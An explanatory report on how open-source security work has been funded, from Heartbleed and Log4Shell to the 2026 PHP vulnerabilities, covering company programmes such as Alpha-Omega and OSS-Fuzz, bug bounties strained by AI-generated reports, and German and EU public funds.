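# Who has paid for open-source security, and who could pay for AI-scale hardening

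## What is open-source security work, and why does nobody have to pay for it?

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, use, change and share, usually free of charge. Most software contains some of it. A company that builds a payroll system or a hospital's booking site writes part of the code itself and takes the rest from open-source projects. Each project has one or more maintainers, who decide what goes into it and release new versions, often without pay. Software that a program needs in order to work is called a dependency. Dependencies have their own dependencies, so a finished product can depend on hundreds of projects, most of which its makers have never looked at.

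Log4j is a library, meaning ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs. It keeps a log of what a program written in the language Java is doing (a user signed in at 9:14, a payment failed at 9:15). Few programmers want to write that code again, so Log4j is used in online shops, games, company databases and many other programs. The Log4j project is said to be upstream, and the products and organisations that use its code are downstream. A vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker can use, spreads downstream with the code. When a severe one came to light in Log4j in 2021, the products that contained the affected versions had it too, and many people first had to find out whether the products they were running contained Log4j at all.

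Users of open-source code don't have to pay for its upkeep. Open-source licences allow use without a fee, so a bank that relies on Log4j owes its maintainers nothing. The common licences also disclaim any warranty, so the maintainers have no obligation to the bank, even to provide a fix. Security work on the code therefore depends on somebody choosing to do it or fund it.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

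PHP, an open-source programming language that web servers use to build pages, is a convenient example of security work because its maintainers have described most of the work publicly.

Someone first has to find the flaw, by reading the code closely or running tools on it. These tools include fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of malformed inputs to make it fail, and increasingly AI models. The finders are often outsiders, such as security firms, academics and hobbyists. Their employers pay for their time, if anyone does, unless a funder commissions an audit. In 2024, the Sovereign Tech Agency, which the German government finances, paid for PHP's first external audit in years. OSTIF, a nonprofit that arranges such audits, organised it, and the security firm Quarkslab carried it out. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) lists 27 issues, 17 of them with security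 implications. The budget did not cover the whole codebase, so the auditors reviewed only the most critical parts.

The next step is triage, which means checking whether a reported flaw is real, new and serious. Maintainers do this work, often without pay, and AI tools have sharply increased the number of reports they get. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that between July 1 and mid-October 2026, the PHP security team published 15 vulnerabilities and handled over 100 other reports of flaws that were not real, had already been reported or could not be reproduced. That is six or seven such reports for every published vulnerability. AI helps the team sort the reports, but a person makes every decision.

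Maintainers also write the patch, the change to the code that removes the flaw, either in their own time or while paid by an employer or foundation. A patch may be a single line, but it can also be hard to engineer, because a change deep inside a language can break programs that relied on the old behaviour, and the same mistake can occur in many places. Volker Dusch is a security engineer with the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, he told Barnes (2026) that missing one such place would have meant another release.

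The PHP project releases fixes as source code, but most users get PHP from the makers of operating systems such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, or from Docker Hub, a site that offers software packaged ready to run. Each of these distributors has to package the fix. For a serious flaw, the maintainers share the patch with them confidentially before release, under an embargo, so that everyone can publish at the same time. Commercial distributors pay staff to do this work, while volunteers do much of it at Debian.

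Whoever runs a server then has to install the new version at their own cost. A firm that does this protects itself, while money spent on the earlier work of finding, checking, patching and releasing protects everyone who uses the code, regardless of who paid.

### Public goods and free riding

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less of it for others and nobody can exclude people who have not paid. A published fix to an open-source project is close to a pure public good. Each additional firm can install it at no extra cost to the maintainers, and the licence gives every firm the same rights.

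Suppose 1,000 firms use a library with a flaw that would cost each of them $10,000, and the flaw costs $100,000 to fix. The fix would save the firms $10 million in total, a hundred times its price. But a firm that paid for it alone would spend $100,000 to save $10,000, so no firm pays for it alone. If the firms split the bill evenly, each would pay $100. Even then, a firm that expects the others to pay is better off keeping its $100, because it gets the fix either way. This is called free riding, and it doesn't require ill will.

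Real firms are in a worse position than this, because they rarely know of a flaw in advance, only that there may be one. If the chance of an attack is one in ten, each firm's expected loss falls to $1,000. The fix is still worth ten times what it costs, but a group paying for it would now need 100 members instead of 10 to break even, and they would all have to trust one another not to drop out.

But if one firm faced a certain loss of $300,000 instead of $10,000, it would pay the whole bill itself, and the other 999 would benefit for free. So even with free riding, we should expect a few heavy users to pay for roughly what they themselves need, which can be much less than the work is worth to everyone.

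### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a severe test of that arrangement, because so many organisations depend on it. One estimate is that it runs about 70 percent of websites, while the tracking firm W3Techs puts it at 75 percent of the sites whose language it can identify. In October 2026, word of two critical flaws in PHP got out before a fix was ready, and governments across Europe switched off their websites.

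Both flaws were in code that runs on nearly every request to a PHP site. PHP caps the memory that a single request may use. In the first flaw, a request that hit the cap at the wrong moment could leave behind half-built data that PHP later treated as valid. In the second, a fatal error could leave PHP pointing at memory that had belonged to an earlier request. Under the right conditions, an attacker could use either flaw to run their own code on the server (remote code execution, or RCE) without logging in. The PHP security team rated both at 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

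A PHP developer on contract to the PHP Foundation had seen the first signs of the memory-cap problem in 2024 while fixing something Quarkslab had reported. Nobody could then show a way to exploit it, and clearer problems took priority. The security team drew up several fixes, but Constantin (2026) recounts in *A structural failure* that one broke compatibility with older code, another created a new way to knock sites offline, and a third required changes to many extensions maintained by other people. The team worked by consensus, feared shipping the wrong choice, and stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation called this a "structural failure" and blamed the team's decision-making and lack of resources.

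A working attack, built with the help of AI, broke the deadlock. The Foundation had got PHP into OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, under which the security firm Calif began an audit on July 30, 2026. On August 11 Calif reported an attack with the same root cause as the 2024 problem, and OpenAI independently reported that cause on the same day. The Alphabet-owned security company Wiz followed on August 24. It had used its own AI research tool together with models from Google and OpenAI, according to EUalive's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble*. Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026) quotes the Wiz researchers as writing that the exploit was at the edge of what human researchers could achieve in practice, and that frontier models had substantially lowered that barrier.

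The Foundation planned a coordinated release for October 22. Two days before, the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online, so it moved the release up to October 21. It didn't release the fix sooner because the distributors were still packaging it. Then Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and Chainguard, one of the distributors, broke the embargo by releasing patched images more than six hours early. Early patches are dangerous because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. Greig (2026) reported in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* that, with AI, most attackers can turn that comparison into a working exploit in under an hour.

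On the evening of October 20, before a fix was public, CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's institutions against cyberattacks, told organisations to identify every PHP application they ran and prepare to patch them all at once. Those that could not should consider isolating their internet-facing applications from public networks until they could apply a fix, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU cybersecurity team says unpatched PHP sites may need to go offline*.

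Many organisations took systems offline pre-emptively. *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the shutdowns for October 21. Germany's federal IT provider took down several sites, and France's interior ministry took down those of its local prefectures. The Netherlands had some of the widest disruption, with its national cyber agency, the Port of Rotterdam, the government portal Overheid.nl, the five largest political parties and numerous hospitals all going offline. Finland's state IT centre shut the government's public web services. A Danish municipal IT company took down the national platform for school communication, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, switched off some of its systems until it could patch them.

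How much harm attackers did is less clear. Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the patches came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), and the web security company Cloudflare reported millions more after the disclosure. These attempts may not have succeeded. Two days after the release, Elizabeth Barron, the Foundation's executive director, said the Foundation had no evidence of successful attacks before the disclosure or on patched sites.

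The PHP project issues fixes only for PHP 8.2 and newer, and a researcher whom Greig interviewed estimated that roughly half of PHP sites run something older. Similarly, the internet-scanning firm Censys found that about 1.5 million of 2.6 million hosts reported a version with no fix. The PHP team did help to arrange patches for some unsupported versions, but funding the PHP project cannot make the owner of a forgotten server install one. Another PHP flaw became public two days after the October release, and Dusch thought it minor by comparison. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that the project was preparing critical updates for it by November 19.

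Very few people did the repair. Barnes names three developers who worked on PHP's code day and night, and says the Foundation pays them full time. In The Express Tribune's *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026), Barron counts one full-time staff member (herself) and 14 mostly part-time contractors. The two accounts are consistent if the three developers are contractors who work full time. In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, Quintin (2026) says a small number of volunteers maintain PHP in their free time. That may be true of much of the project, but paid developers did most of the work on the October fix.

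The wages come from donations and grants. By late October 2026, Open Collective's *PHP Foundation* page, a public record of contributions, showed $762,500 from Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, and $476,670 from JetBrains, which makes programming tools. The Sovereign Tech Fund had given about $214,000 and the Linux Foundation $183,500. The ten largest organisational contributors on the page had paid about $2.05 million in just under five years, or a little over $400,000 a year, and 60 percent of it came from Automattic and JetBrains. The Foundation may also have received money by other routes. Automattic, whose business runs on PHP, pays as the heavy user does in the example above. Company membership is voluntary and costs $12,000, $24,000 or $100,000 a year, according to The PHP Foundation's price list. Open Collective shows only Automattic and JetBrains at the top rate.

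Some of the security work had even shorter-term funding. In May, The PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant from Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, that would pay for one full-time security engineer for six months. Part of the engineer's job was to work out how to continue the work after the grant ended.

Barron called PHP "incredibly underfunded", but whether more money would have prevented the emergency is harder to say. The Foundation explained the delay in a post that also appealed for support, and it said indecision was part of the trouble. The problem had drifted for more than a year and a half, then took ten weeks to fix once several people could work on it full time and through weekends. By then they also had a working attack, which would have hurried a team on any budget. The earlier audit makes a clearer case for money. The first signs of the flaw turned up only because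 a German public body paid for that audit, which PHP's users had not done.

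## What have technology companies paid?

Technology companies have paid for a good deal of open-source security work, often starting after a scare. They usually announce a pledge first, and the money can take months to reach the people who do the work. Companies and foundations publicise pledges much more than payments, so the amount paid is often hard to find.

### Heartbleed and the Core Infrastructure Initiative

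OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts traffic between web servers and browsers. In early April 2014, researchers announced a flaw in it called Heartbleed. Anyone who connected to an affected server could send it a short message, claim it was long, and ask for it back. The server filled out its reply with whatever came next in its memory, which could be a password or the secret key that protected the server's traffic. Millions of web servers and mobile devices contained OpenSSL, according to Digital Trends' *Facebook, Microsoft, Google, and peers pledge support for OpenSSL*. Yet the project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response*.

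The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit through which companies jointly fund open-source projects, launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative on April 24, about two and a half weeks after the news broke. Thirteen companies, among them Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, Intel and Microsoft, each pledged $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in total. Microsoft pledged no more than the hosting company Rackspace. A flat fee is easy to agree on, but it keeps the total low because no company gives more than the least willing member will pay.

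The Linux Foundation (2014) announced the first awards on May 29, about seven weeks after the flaw became public. The recipients were OpenSSL, OpenSSH (which administrators use to log in to remote machines) and the Network Time Protocol (which synchronizes computers' clocks). OpenSSL's share would pay for two full-time developers, and a separate group, the Open Crypto Audit Project, would get money to audit the code. Five more companies had joined by then, and Hitachi and NEC followed in August. If all seven joined on the founders' terms, which is unclear, the pledges rose to $6 million.

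It is uncertain how much of the $3.9 million the companies paid, and outsiders have no obvious way to check whether all of it arrived. The only awards with a published amount seem to be those from June 2015, when the Linux Foundation (2015) announced nearly $500,000 for three more projects. The total was almost certainly larger, because that sum excludes funding for the two OpenSSL developers and the audit.

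### OSS-Fuzz

In December 2016, Google began testing open-source projects for free on its own machines, through a service it named OSS-Fuzz.

A project joins by supplying a fuzz target, a short program that takes bytes and passes them to some part of the project's code. For a library that reads pictures, the target would try to open the bytes as a picture file. Google's machines start from a few valid pictures, change some of the bytes at random, and run the target on the results. If an altered file makes the library run code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer keeps that file and alters it further. Over time, this reaches deeper into the program than purely random bytes would.

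Many memory errors don't crash a program. A server attacked through Heartbleed kept working normally while it leaked data. So Google's *OSS-Fuzz Reward Program Rules* also call for projects to support sanitizers, which are checks that halt the program as soon as it accesses memory it shouldn't. When a check halts the program, OSS-Fuzz saves the input that caused the error and sends a report to the maintainers, who still have to write the fix.

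*OSS-Fuzz* (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017) reports that after five months, 47 projects had joined the service, which was running 10 trillion test inputs a day. The service had found more than 1,000 bugs, including 264 potential vulnerabilities. OSS-Fuzz has kept running, so the count should now be much higher.

Writing fuzz targets takes time, and many of the people who would write them are volunteers, so Google began paying for the work in 2017. SoS-VO's *Google Shells Out $600,000 for OSS-Fuzz Project Integrations* gives the original rewards as $1,000 to $20,000 per project, with the maximum rising to $30,000 in 2023. In February 2023, Google (2023) reported having paid "over $600,000" to more than 65 contributors in about five years, or around $9,000 each and about $120,000 a year. Google doesn't seem to have published a later total. The rewards were for connecting projects to OSS-Fuzz,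 not for fixing the bugs it then finds.

Google put no price on the computing in these announcements. Ten trillion inputs a day is about 116 million a second. If one processor core can test 5,000 inputs a second, the job needs about 23,000 cores, which would cost about $2 million a year to rent at one cent per core per hour. The testing speed and rental price are both guesses, so the estimate could be several times too high or too low. Google also owns its machines, and running them costs it less than renting would. Even so, the computing was probably worth several times the cash.

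### OpenSSF and the plan of 2022

Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's executive director, had wanted the Core Infrastructure Initiative to end "reactive, crisis-driven responses". In December 2021, a severe flaw in Log4j, known as Log4Shell, led to another crisis-driven response.

By then the Linux Foundation had a larger body for this purpose, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Earlier in 2021, OpenSSF had raised $10 million in commitments from members, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Source Security Foundation Raises $10 Million in New Commitments*. The members included technology companies and the banks JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley, which use a lot of open-source code but don't sell it as their main business.

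In May 2022, five months after Log4Shell, the two foundations met US officials and about 90 executives and published a plan to spend about $150 million over two years. Its ten parts included making projects' code safer to begin with, finding and fixing flaws sooner, and getting patches to users faster. Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware together pledged over $30 million, about a fifth of the planned amount. Dark Reading's *Open Source Security Gets $30M Boost From Industry Heavy Hitters* quotes Brian Behlendorf, then OpenSSF's general manager, as conceding that $150 million was "a meaningful amount".

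Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, accounted for $10 million of the pledges. Companies also promised staff. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source Software Security* reports that Google, for example, announced an "Open Source Maintenance Crew" of its engineers to work with upstream maintainers. Staff time can be worth more to a project than money, but it is hard to value and companies can easily redirect it later.

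It is also hard to tell how much of this was new money. The IEEE Computer Society cites a Linux Foundation poll in which the foundation's stakeholders reported that they already spent more than $110 million and employed about 100 people full time to secure open-source software. That presumably includes work to protect their own products. A company already doing such work could meet part of its pledge by relabelling what it had already planned, although there is no evidence that any of the six did.

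Nobody seems to have published an account of how much the companies paid of the $30 million they pledged, or what happened to the other $120 million of the plan. The best available check is Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF fund that reports its grants each year. It awarded about $7.3 million in 2023 and 2024 combined. Even if all of that counted towards the plan, it would be only about a quarter of the pledges and 5 percent of the plan. Other payments may have gone directly to projects or through OpenSSF itself, but OpenSSF's own grants are small. Its technical council awarded just over $660,000 in 2025, according to OpenSSF (2026).

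The $150 million is best read as an estimate of need, although people still cite it as what the industry planned to spend. The $30 million was a pledge, and the traceable payments total less than that.

### Alpha-Omega, year by year

Google and Microsoft started Alpha-Omega in February 2022, two months after Log4Shell, with a joint grant of $5 million, according to Alpha-Omega's *Reports*. The fund's Alpha side pays for security work at a small number of very important projects and foundations, while its Omega side uses automated tools and some expert help to look for vulnerabilities across the 10,000 most critical projects.

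Scovetta of Microsoft and Winser of Google described the first year's recipients but gave no total. They also announced that AWS had agreed to provide $2.5 million, which may have been part of the $10 million it had pledged in May. Later figures come from Alpha-Omega's summary of 2023, its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) and, for 2025, its *Scaling Open Source Security with AI*.

| Year | Grants | Main uses |
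|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Total unclear | Security work at Node.js, jQuery and the Eclipse, Rust and Python foundations |
| 2023 | Over $2.8 million | Ten grants to eight organisations, including for security staff and an audit of OpenSSL |
| 2024 | Nearly $4.5 million | Security staff at ten organisations, audits, and work on the Linux kernel |
| 2025 | Over $7 million | Over $3.5 million for security engineers, $1.25 million for more than 60 audits, $1.75 million for package registries |

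Programmers download dependencies from package registries, such as PyPI for Python. An attacker who gets a malicious package into a registry may reach everyone who installs it, so securing registries is a good use of a limited budget.

The three uses listed for 2025 total $6.5 million. The rest presumably went to smaller items, such as the dozens of meetings and workshops Alpha-Omega also mentions. OpenSSF reports that $5.8 million was invested in 14 critical projects that year, and it mentions the audits separately. Adding the $1.25 million for audits brings its figure to $7.05 million, so the two accounts probably describe the same spending.

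The grants vary a lot in size. An average audit in 2025 cost about $20,000. In 2024, the FreeBSD operating system got $137,500 for an audit of two important pieces of its code and a review of how its developers work. The security firm Synacktiv did the code audit and found critical flaws in FreeBSD's software for running virtual machines, including some that let an attacker inside a virtual machine take control of the host computer. FreeBSD's security team then fixed the flaws.

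The Omega side covers far more code, but less closely. The firm OpenRefactory used two grants in 2024 to analyse over 9,000 packages and reported 75 security and reliability bugs, about one for every 120 packages. Thirty of the bugs were of high severity. Given what AI models found in open-source code two years later, the packages must have contained many more flaws.

By March 2026 Alpha-Omega had made over 70 grants worth more than $20 million. Its published totals for 2023 through 2025 add up to about $14.3 million. That leaves nearly $6 million for 2022 and the first weeks of 2026, unless the $20 million figure includes grants awarded but not yet paid.

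Google, Microsoft and AWS supplied nearly all of the money up to that point, as far as the annual reports show. All three run huge amounts of open-source code to sell cloud computing, so, like Automattic with PHP, they could lose a lot from flaws in that code.

### The $12.5 million of March 2026

The next round of giving was a response to the work AI was creating, rather than to a single famous flaw. AI models had begun to find real vulnerabilities in large numbers, people were also using them to produce worthless reports in bulk, and somebody had to deal with the results. AWS pointed to the February 2026 announcement that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found and validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software in an initial round of research.

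On March 17, 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF to manage. The seven donors belong to five corporate groups, because Microsoft owns GitHub, and Google and Google DeepMind have the same parent. AWS gave $2.5 million, a fifth of the total, so the five groups appear to have contributed equally, much as the founders of the Core Infrastructure Initiative did in 2014.

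The Linux Foundation called the money grants. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2026) wrote for Google in *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* that the companies were "pledging" it. It isn't clear when they paid or how long the sum has to last.

Alpha-Omega wants to help at least 10,000 critical projects use advanced AI security tools before attackers can widely do the same. It also hopes to reach 100,000 maintainers with guidance and training. Spending the whole $12.5 million on the first goal would provide $1,250 per project, about a sixteenth of the price of an average audit in 2025. So the plan can only work if most projects need very little individual help, or if somebody else supplies the tools and labour. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said in the announcement that grant funding alone would not solve the problem, but he thought OpenSSF could help overworked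 maintainers with triage.

In May 2026, about two months after the announcement, Alpha-Omega began placing paid security engineers with open-source organisations for six months at a time. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* (Security Engineers in Residence) lists 26 engineers across 11 ecosystems, including PHP, Node.js, Rust, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel. The PHP Foundation's engineer, whose grant also dates from May, appears to be one of the 26. Alpha-Omega has since renewed the programme for another six months, which postpones the question of who pays afterwards.

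The engineers check findings before passing them to maintainers, help write patches, and coordinate releases. People to do this work become scarce when reports flood in. Alpha-Omega projects that the engineers will validate, triage or fix about 7,300 findings in six months, or roughly 11 a week each. It extrapolated that number from surveys that each covered two weeks, so the number is a rough guide to their workload. It also counts findings that were only triaged together with findings that were fixed.

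Open-source security teams have plenty to do. Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, issued 256 security advisories in the five months to the end of October 2026, according to Alpha-Omega. That was more than it had issued in the previous two and a half years. At OSTIF, the nonprofit that organised PHP's audit, six researchers are working through a backlog of roughly 450 reported issues. Poireault (2026) reports in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* that OpenSSL's security inbox now receives roughly 70 reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine.

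That is nearly an eightfold increase at OpenSSL. The new money is less than twice what Alpha-Omega paid out in 2025, and Alpha-Omega has to share it with OpenSSF. AI can make each engineer faster, so funding doesn't have to grow as fast as the number of reports, but the gap between the two is wide. Over the following months, companies announced several more efforts, including Anthropic's Project Glasswing, OpenAI's Daybreak, IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, and Athena from the security company Chainguard.

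### GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund

GitHub, a site where developers store and work on code, hosts a large share of open-source projects. Its Secure Open Source Fund makes much smaller grants than Alpha-Omega and gives them directly to projects. Each project gets $10,000 and a three-week course on subjects such as anticipating how an attacker might approach the code and handling vulnerability reports.

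The first three rounds gave $1.38 million to 138 projects, including curl, Node.js and the main version of Python in the third round, according to GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain*. GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* reports that a fourth round began in April 2026, with 50 more projects and over $500,000. The total is now 188 projects and about $1.9 million. Besides Microsoft, the 14 funding partners include American Express, Shopify, Stripe and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a wider group of funders than Alpha-Omega's.

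GitHub pays $6,000 of each grant during the course and $2,000 at each of two security check-ins, after six and twelve months. A project can receive most of its money within three weeks of starting, which is faster than under any of the programmes that followed Heartbleed or Log4Shell. But the totals include the full $10,000 for each project, even instalments not yet due. For the fourth round, the last $100,000 or so won't fall due until 2027.

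Ten thousand dollars would not pay a security engineer for long, and the fund mostly offers training. GitHub reports that the projects have issued 191 new CVEs (public identifiers for vulnerabilities) and found and dealt with more than 600 leaked passwords, keys and similar secrets. It also reports that 99 percent of the third round's projects finished with GitHub's core security features switched on. That last figure partly measures use of GitHub's own product, although the features can be useful.

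### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a vulnerability privately to the people who can fix it. Large companies run bounties for their own products. Google paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*.

Most open-source projects can't afford anything like that. The Internet Bug Bounty, which the security company HackerOne operates, tried to help by pooling donations from software companies. It had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. That is a little over $100,000 a year. In 2025 alone, Google paid out more than eleven times the Internet Bug Bounty's total since 2012.

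Curl and the Internet Bug Bounty both stopped paying in early 2026, partly because of AI, though the problem had changed by the time the second one stopped. Curl, an open-source tool for moving data over the internet, had run a bounty through HackerOne since April 2019. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, ended it on January 31, 2026. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), on daniel.haxx.se, calls the decision "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting".

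Anyone could ask an AI model for a vulnerability report and send it to curl in the hope of a reward. Most such reports were poor. One might take a few minutes to produce, but a maintainer might need hours to establish that the flaw wasn't real. Even if only one report in a hundred won a bounty, sending them could be worthwhile for the sender, while the maintainers had to check the other ninety-nine. Without a reward, people have less reason to send reports on the off chance that one is right.

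Stenberg also moved curl's security reports from HackerOne to GitHub at the end of January, but quickly regretted it. Curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without bounties, as he explained in *curl security moves again* (2026), on daniel.haxx.se. Nextcloud, which makes open-source software for storing and sharing files, has also suspended payments because of bad AI-generated reports. It now accepts only reports that the sender has checked by hand and can support with screenshots, according to heise online's *Due to AI*.

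HackerOne closed the Internet Bug Bounty to new submissions at the end of March. It said that AI-assisted research had made discovery faster and broader, and that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) describes the people who receive the reports as overwhelmed. The programme had spent 80 percent of its payouts on new discoveries and 20 percent on helping to fix them. That split made sense when few people could find a serious flaw. Once AI can find many of them easily, rewarding each discovery mostly brings more reports to the same few maintainers.

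Valid reports can burden maintainers as much as bad ones. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief security architect, told Poireault that maintainers had faced an influx of genuine findings since the spring of 2026, and that Stenberg had come to see the value of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. In May Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, described the kernel's private security mailing list as "almost entirely unmanageable", because different researchers were using the same tools and reporting the same flaws. Under a bounty programme, researchers who reported the same flaw would have been competing for one reward.

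There is still a case for paying finders. Someone who discovers a serious flaw in widely used software can often sell it to people who intend to exploit it, and a bounty gives them an honest alternative. Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, had offered such rewards through the Internet Bug Bounty since 2016. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the project has no bounty budget of its own, so its rewards stopped when the shared pool did. The project still takes reports through HackerOne and has asked organisations that depend on Node.js to consider sponsoring a new programme.

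## What have governments in Europe and the United States paid?

Taxation is the usual answer to free riding. A government that wants an open-source library fixed doesn't have to persuade a thousand firms to contribute, because it has already collected their taxes. But governments can free-ride on each other. Germany has paid to fix widely used libraries since 2022, even though it has only about 4 percent of the world's economy and most of the benefit probably goes to people who pay no German tax. The European Union has spent much more on open-source software in total, but mainly on creating new programs. The US government has spent its money on prizes, a catalogue of known flaws, and coordination.

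### Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund

Germany's governing parties promised in their 2021 coalition agreement to fund open source, and the Log4j flaw soon made that promise look more urgent. The economics ministry commissioned a feasibility study, parliament provided €3.5 million in 2022, and the Sovereign Tech Fund opened its first funding round that October, according to *Funding open source* (2025), a case study by the European Commission's Open Source Observatory (OSOR). The state-owned Sovereign Tech Agency has run the fund since 2024.

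The fund pays for software that other software is built on, such as libraries, encryption tools and the programs that developers use to download dependencies. It does not pay for prototypes or anything that people use directly, such as messaging apps. App makers have a better chance of earning money from their users than library maintainers do. Applicants can live anywhere in the world.

The Sovereign Tech Agency's *Applications Open* describes how the fund chooses projects. The proposed work must cost more than €50,000 and must not already have funding from another public body. Staff then consider how much other software uses the technology, how much it matters to sectors such as health care and energy, and what the public would gain. They also ask whether the plan is realistic and whether the applicants know the code well enough to carry it out. Another criterion, "vulnerability", means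 that important work on the project lacks money or cannot get done for some other structural reason, so a project with no known flaws can still score well on it.

This review takes up to ten weeks. A programme manager then works with the applicants to define the tasks and the price, and outside experts comment on the result, which can take another eight weeks. The legal checks and the contract take up to eight more. The whole process, from application to the start of work, can therefore take 26 weeks, or about six months. The PHP team's rush to a fix took ten weeks, as long as the initial review alone can take.

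Parliament had not approved a 2025 budget before that year's election, so the government was operating on a provisional one, and the agency warned applicants to expect delays of up to several months.

The German government gives successful applicants a contract instead of a grant. It buys maintenance under public procurement law and pays in stages as developers complete the agreed work. This gives the government a clear idea of what it is buying, and OSOR describes the reporting requirements as light. But procurement rules tend to favour the lowest price, which is a poor guide to the value of work on shared code. Milestones also suit planned improvements better than day-to-day security work, because maintainers can't predict which flaws people will report.

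The fund's €686,400 contract with the FreeBSD Foundation, which develops the FreeBSD operating system, is a good example of what it buys. Work began in August 2024. Developers were to make FreeBSD's build process harder to tamper with, automate more testing, and reduce the backlog of old problems in the code. They were also to improve the security controls on the outside programs that FreeBSD distributes and keep better inventories of the system's components. This work makes future flaws less likely or easier to fix. Alpha-Omega's much smaller grant to FreeBSD that year mainly paid people to look for existing flaws. A project needs both kinds of work, but counting the vulnerabilities found measures only the second.

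The table's budget figures through 2025 come from OSOR. The later ones come from *Der Bundeshaushalt 2027 aus Sicht der digitalen Wirtschaft* (2026), in which Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, reviews the draft federal budget.

| Year | Budget | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €3.5 million | Start-up funding for the Sovereign Tech Fund |
| 2023 | €11.5 million | The fund |
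| 2024 | €17 million | The fund |
| 2025 | €17 million | The fund, as projected in June 2025 |
| 2026 | At most about €28.7 million | A budget line that may include other programmes |
| 2027 | At most €28.3 million | The same line in the cabinet's draft budget |

The last two figures don't show whether the fund is getting more or less than it did in 2025. The line that held its money that year was called "Digital Sovereignty and Sovereign Tech". The name no longer includes "Sovereign Tech", and Bitkom finds it unclear what the line now covers.

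Developers also receive only part of the fund's budget. The usual figure, over €24.6 million for more than 60 projects, covers 2022 to June 2025, though some people still quoted it in 2026. The total had already reached about €23.5 million by late 2024, so it grew by only about €1 million in the following six months or so. The provisional budget is the most likely reason.

The fund's budgets for 2022 through 2024 add up to €32 million, so roughly three-quarters had gone into projects by the end of 2024. The rest presumably paid for staff, outside experts and other activities, or was not yet under contract. If the same share of the 2025 budget reached projects, the total by the end of that year would be about €36 million. Some of that would still be unpaid, because developers get paid only as they finish each stage.

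The Sovereign Tech Fund gave an average project about €400,000, compared with about $10,000 from GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund. That is enough to employ several developers for a year, but the Sovereign Tech Fund has to turn most applicants away. Between March 2023 and November 2024, it received more than 500 submissions proposing over €114 million of work, according to the Sovereign Tech Agency. All the money it had invested by then would have paid for only about a fifth of that work. Some of the proposals were surely weak, but the fund could probably have spent several times its budget on reasonable ones.

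Germany's 2027 draft budget includes €501 million for the security of federal IT systems, about 18 times as much as the whole budget line that may contain the Sovereign Tech Fund. Some of that difference is justified, since the government has many systems and nobody else will secure them. But many of those systems run open-source code whose maintenance the smaller budget line funds.

### How the EU's money reaches small projects

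The Next Generation Internet initiative (NGI), which the European Commission launched in 2018, pays for much smaller pieces of work than the Sovereign Tech Fund does. EU research grants usually go to groups of universities and companies that have staff to handle the paperwork. A developer who needs €20,000 to improve an encryption tool could easily spend working time worth much of that sum on the application. The Commission therefore gives a large grant to an intermediary, which divides it into small ones, an arrangement the EU calls "financial support to third parties".

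NLnet, a Dutch foundation, is the best-known intermediary. Developers apply through a short online form, usually in one of several rounds a year. NLnet's staff compare the applications and question the promising applicants, and independent reviewers check the choices. A first grant is typically between €5,000 and €50,000, and the top of that range is about the size of the Sovereign Tech Fund's smallest contracts. NLnet and the developer agree on a list of tasks with a price for each, and NLnet pays when a task is done. NLnet has also arranged for Radically Open Security, a Dutch security company, to review projects that NLnet funds.

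The European Commission's *Annexes to the Communication on European Tech Sovereignty* (June 2026) puts the money mobilised for NGI since 2018 at about €190 million, for more than 1,700 projects. That is much less than the €337 million the EU is often said to have spent. The amounts behind the higher figure are €250 million, €62 million and €27 million, which add up to €339 million. The €2 million difference may be only rounding.

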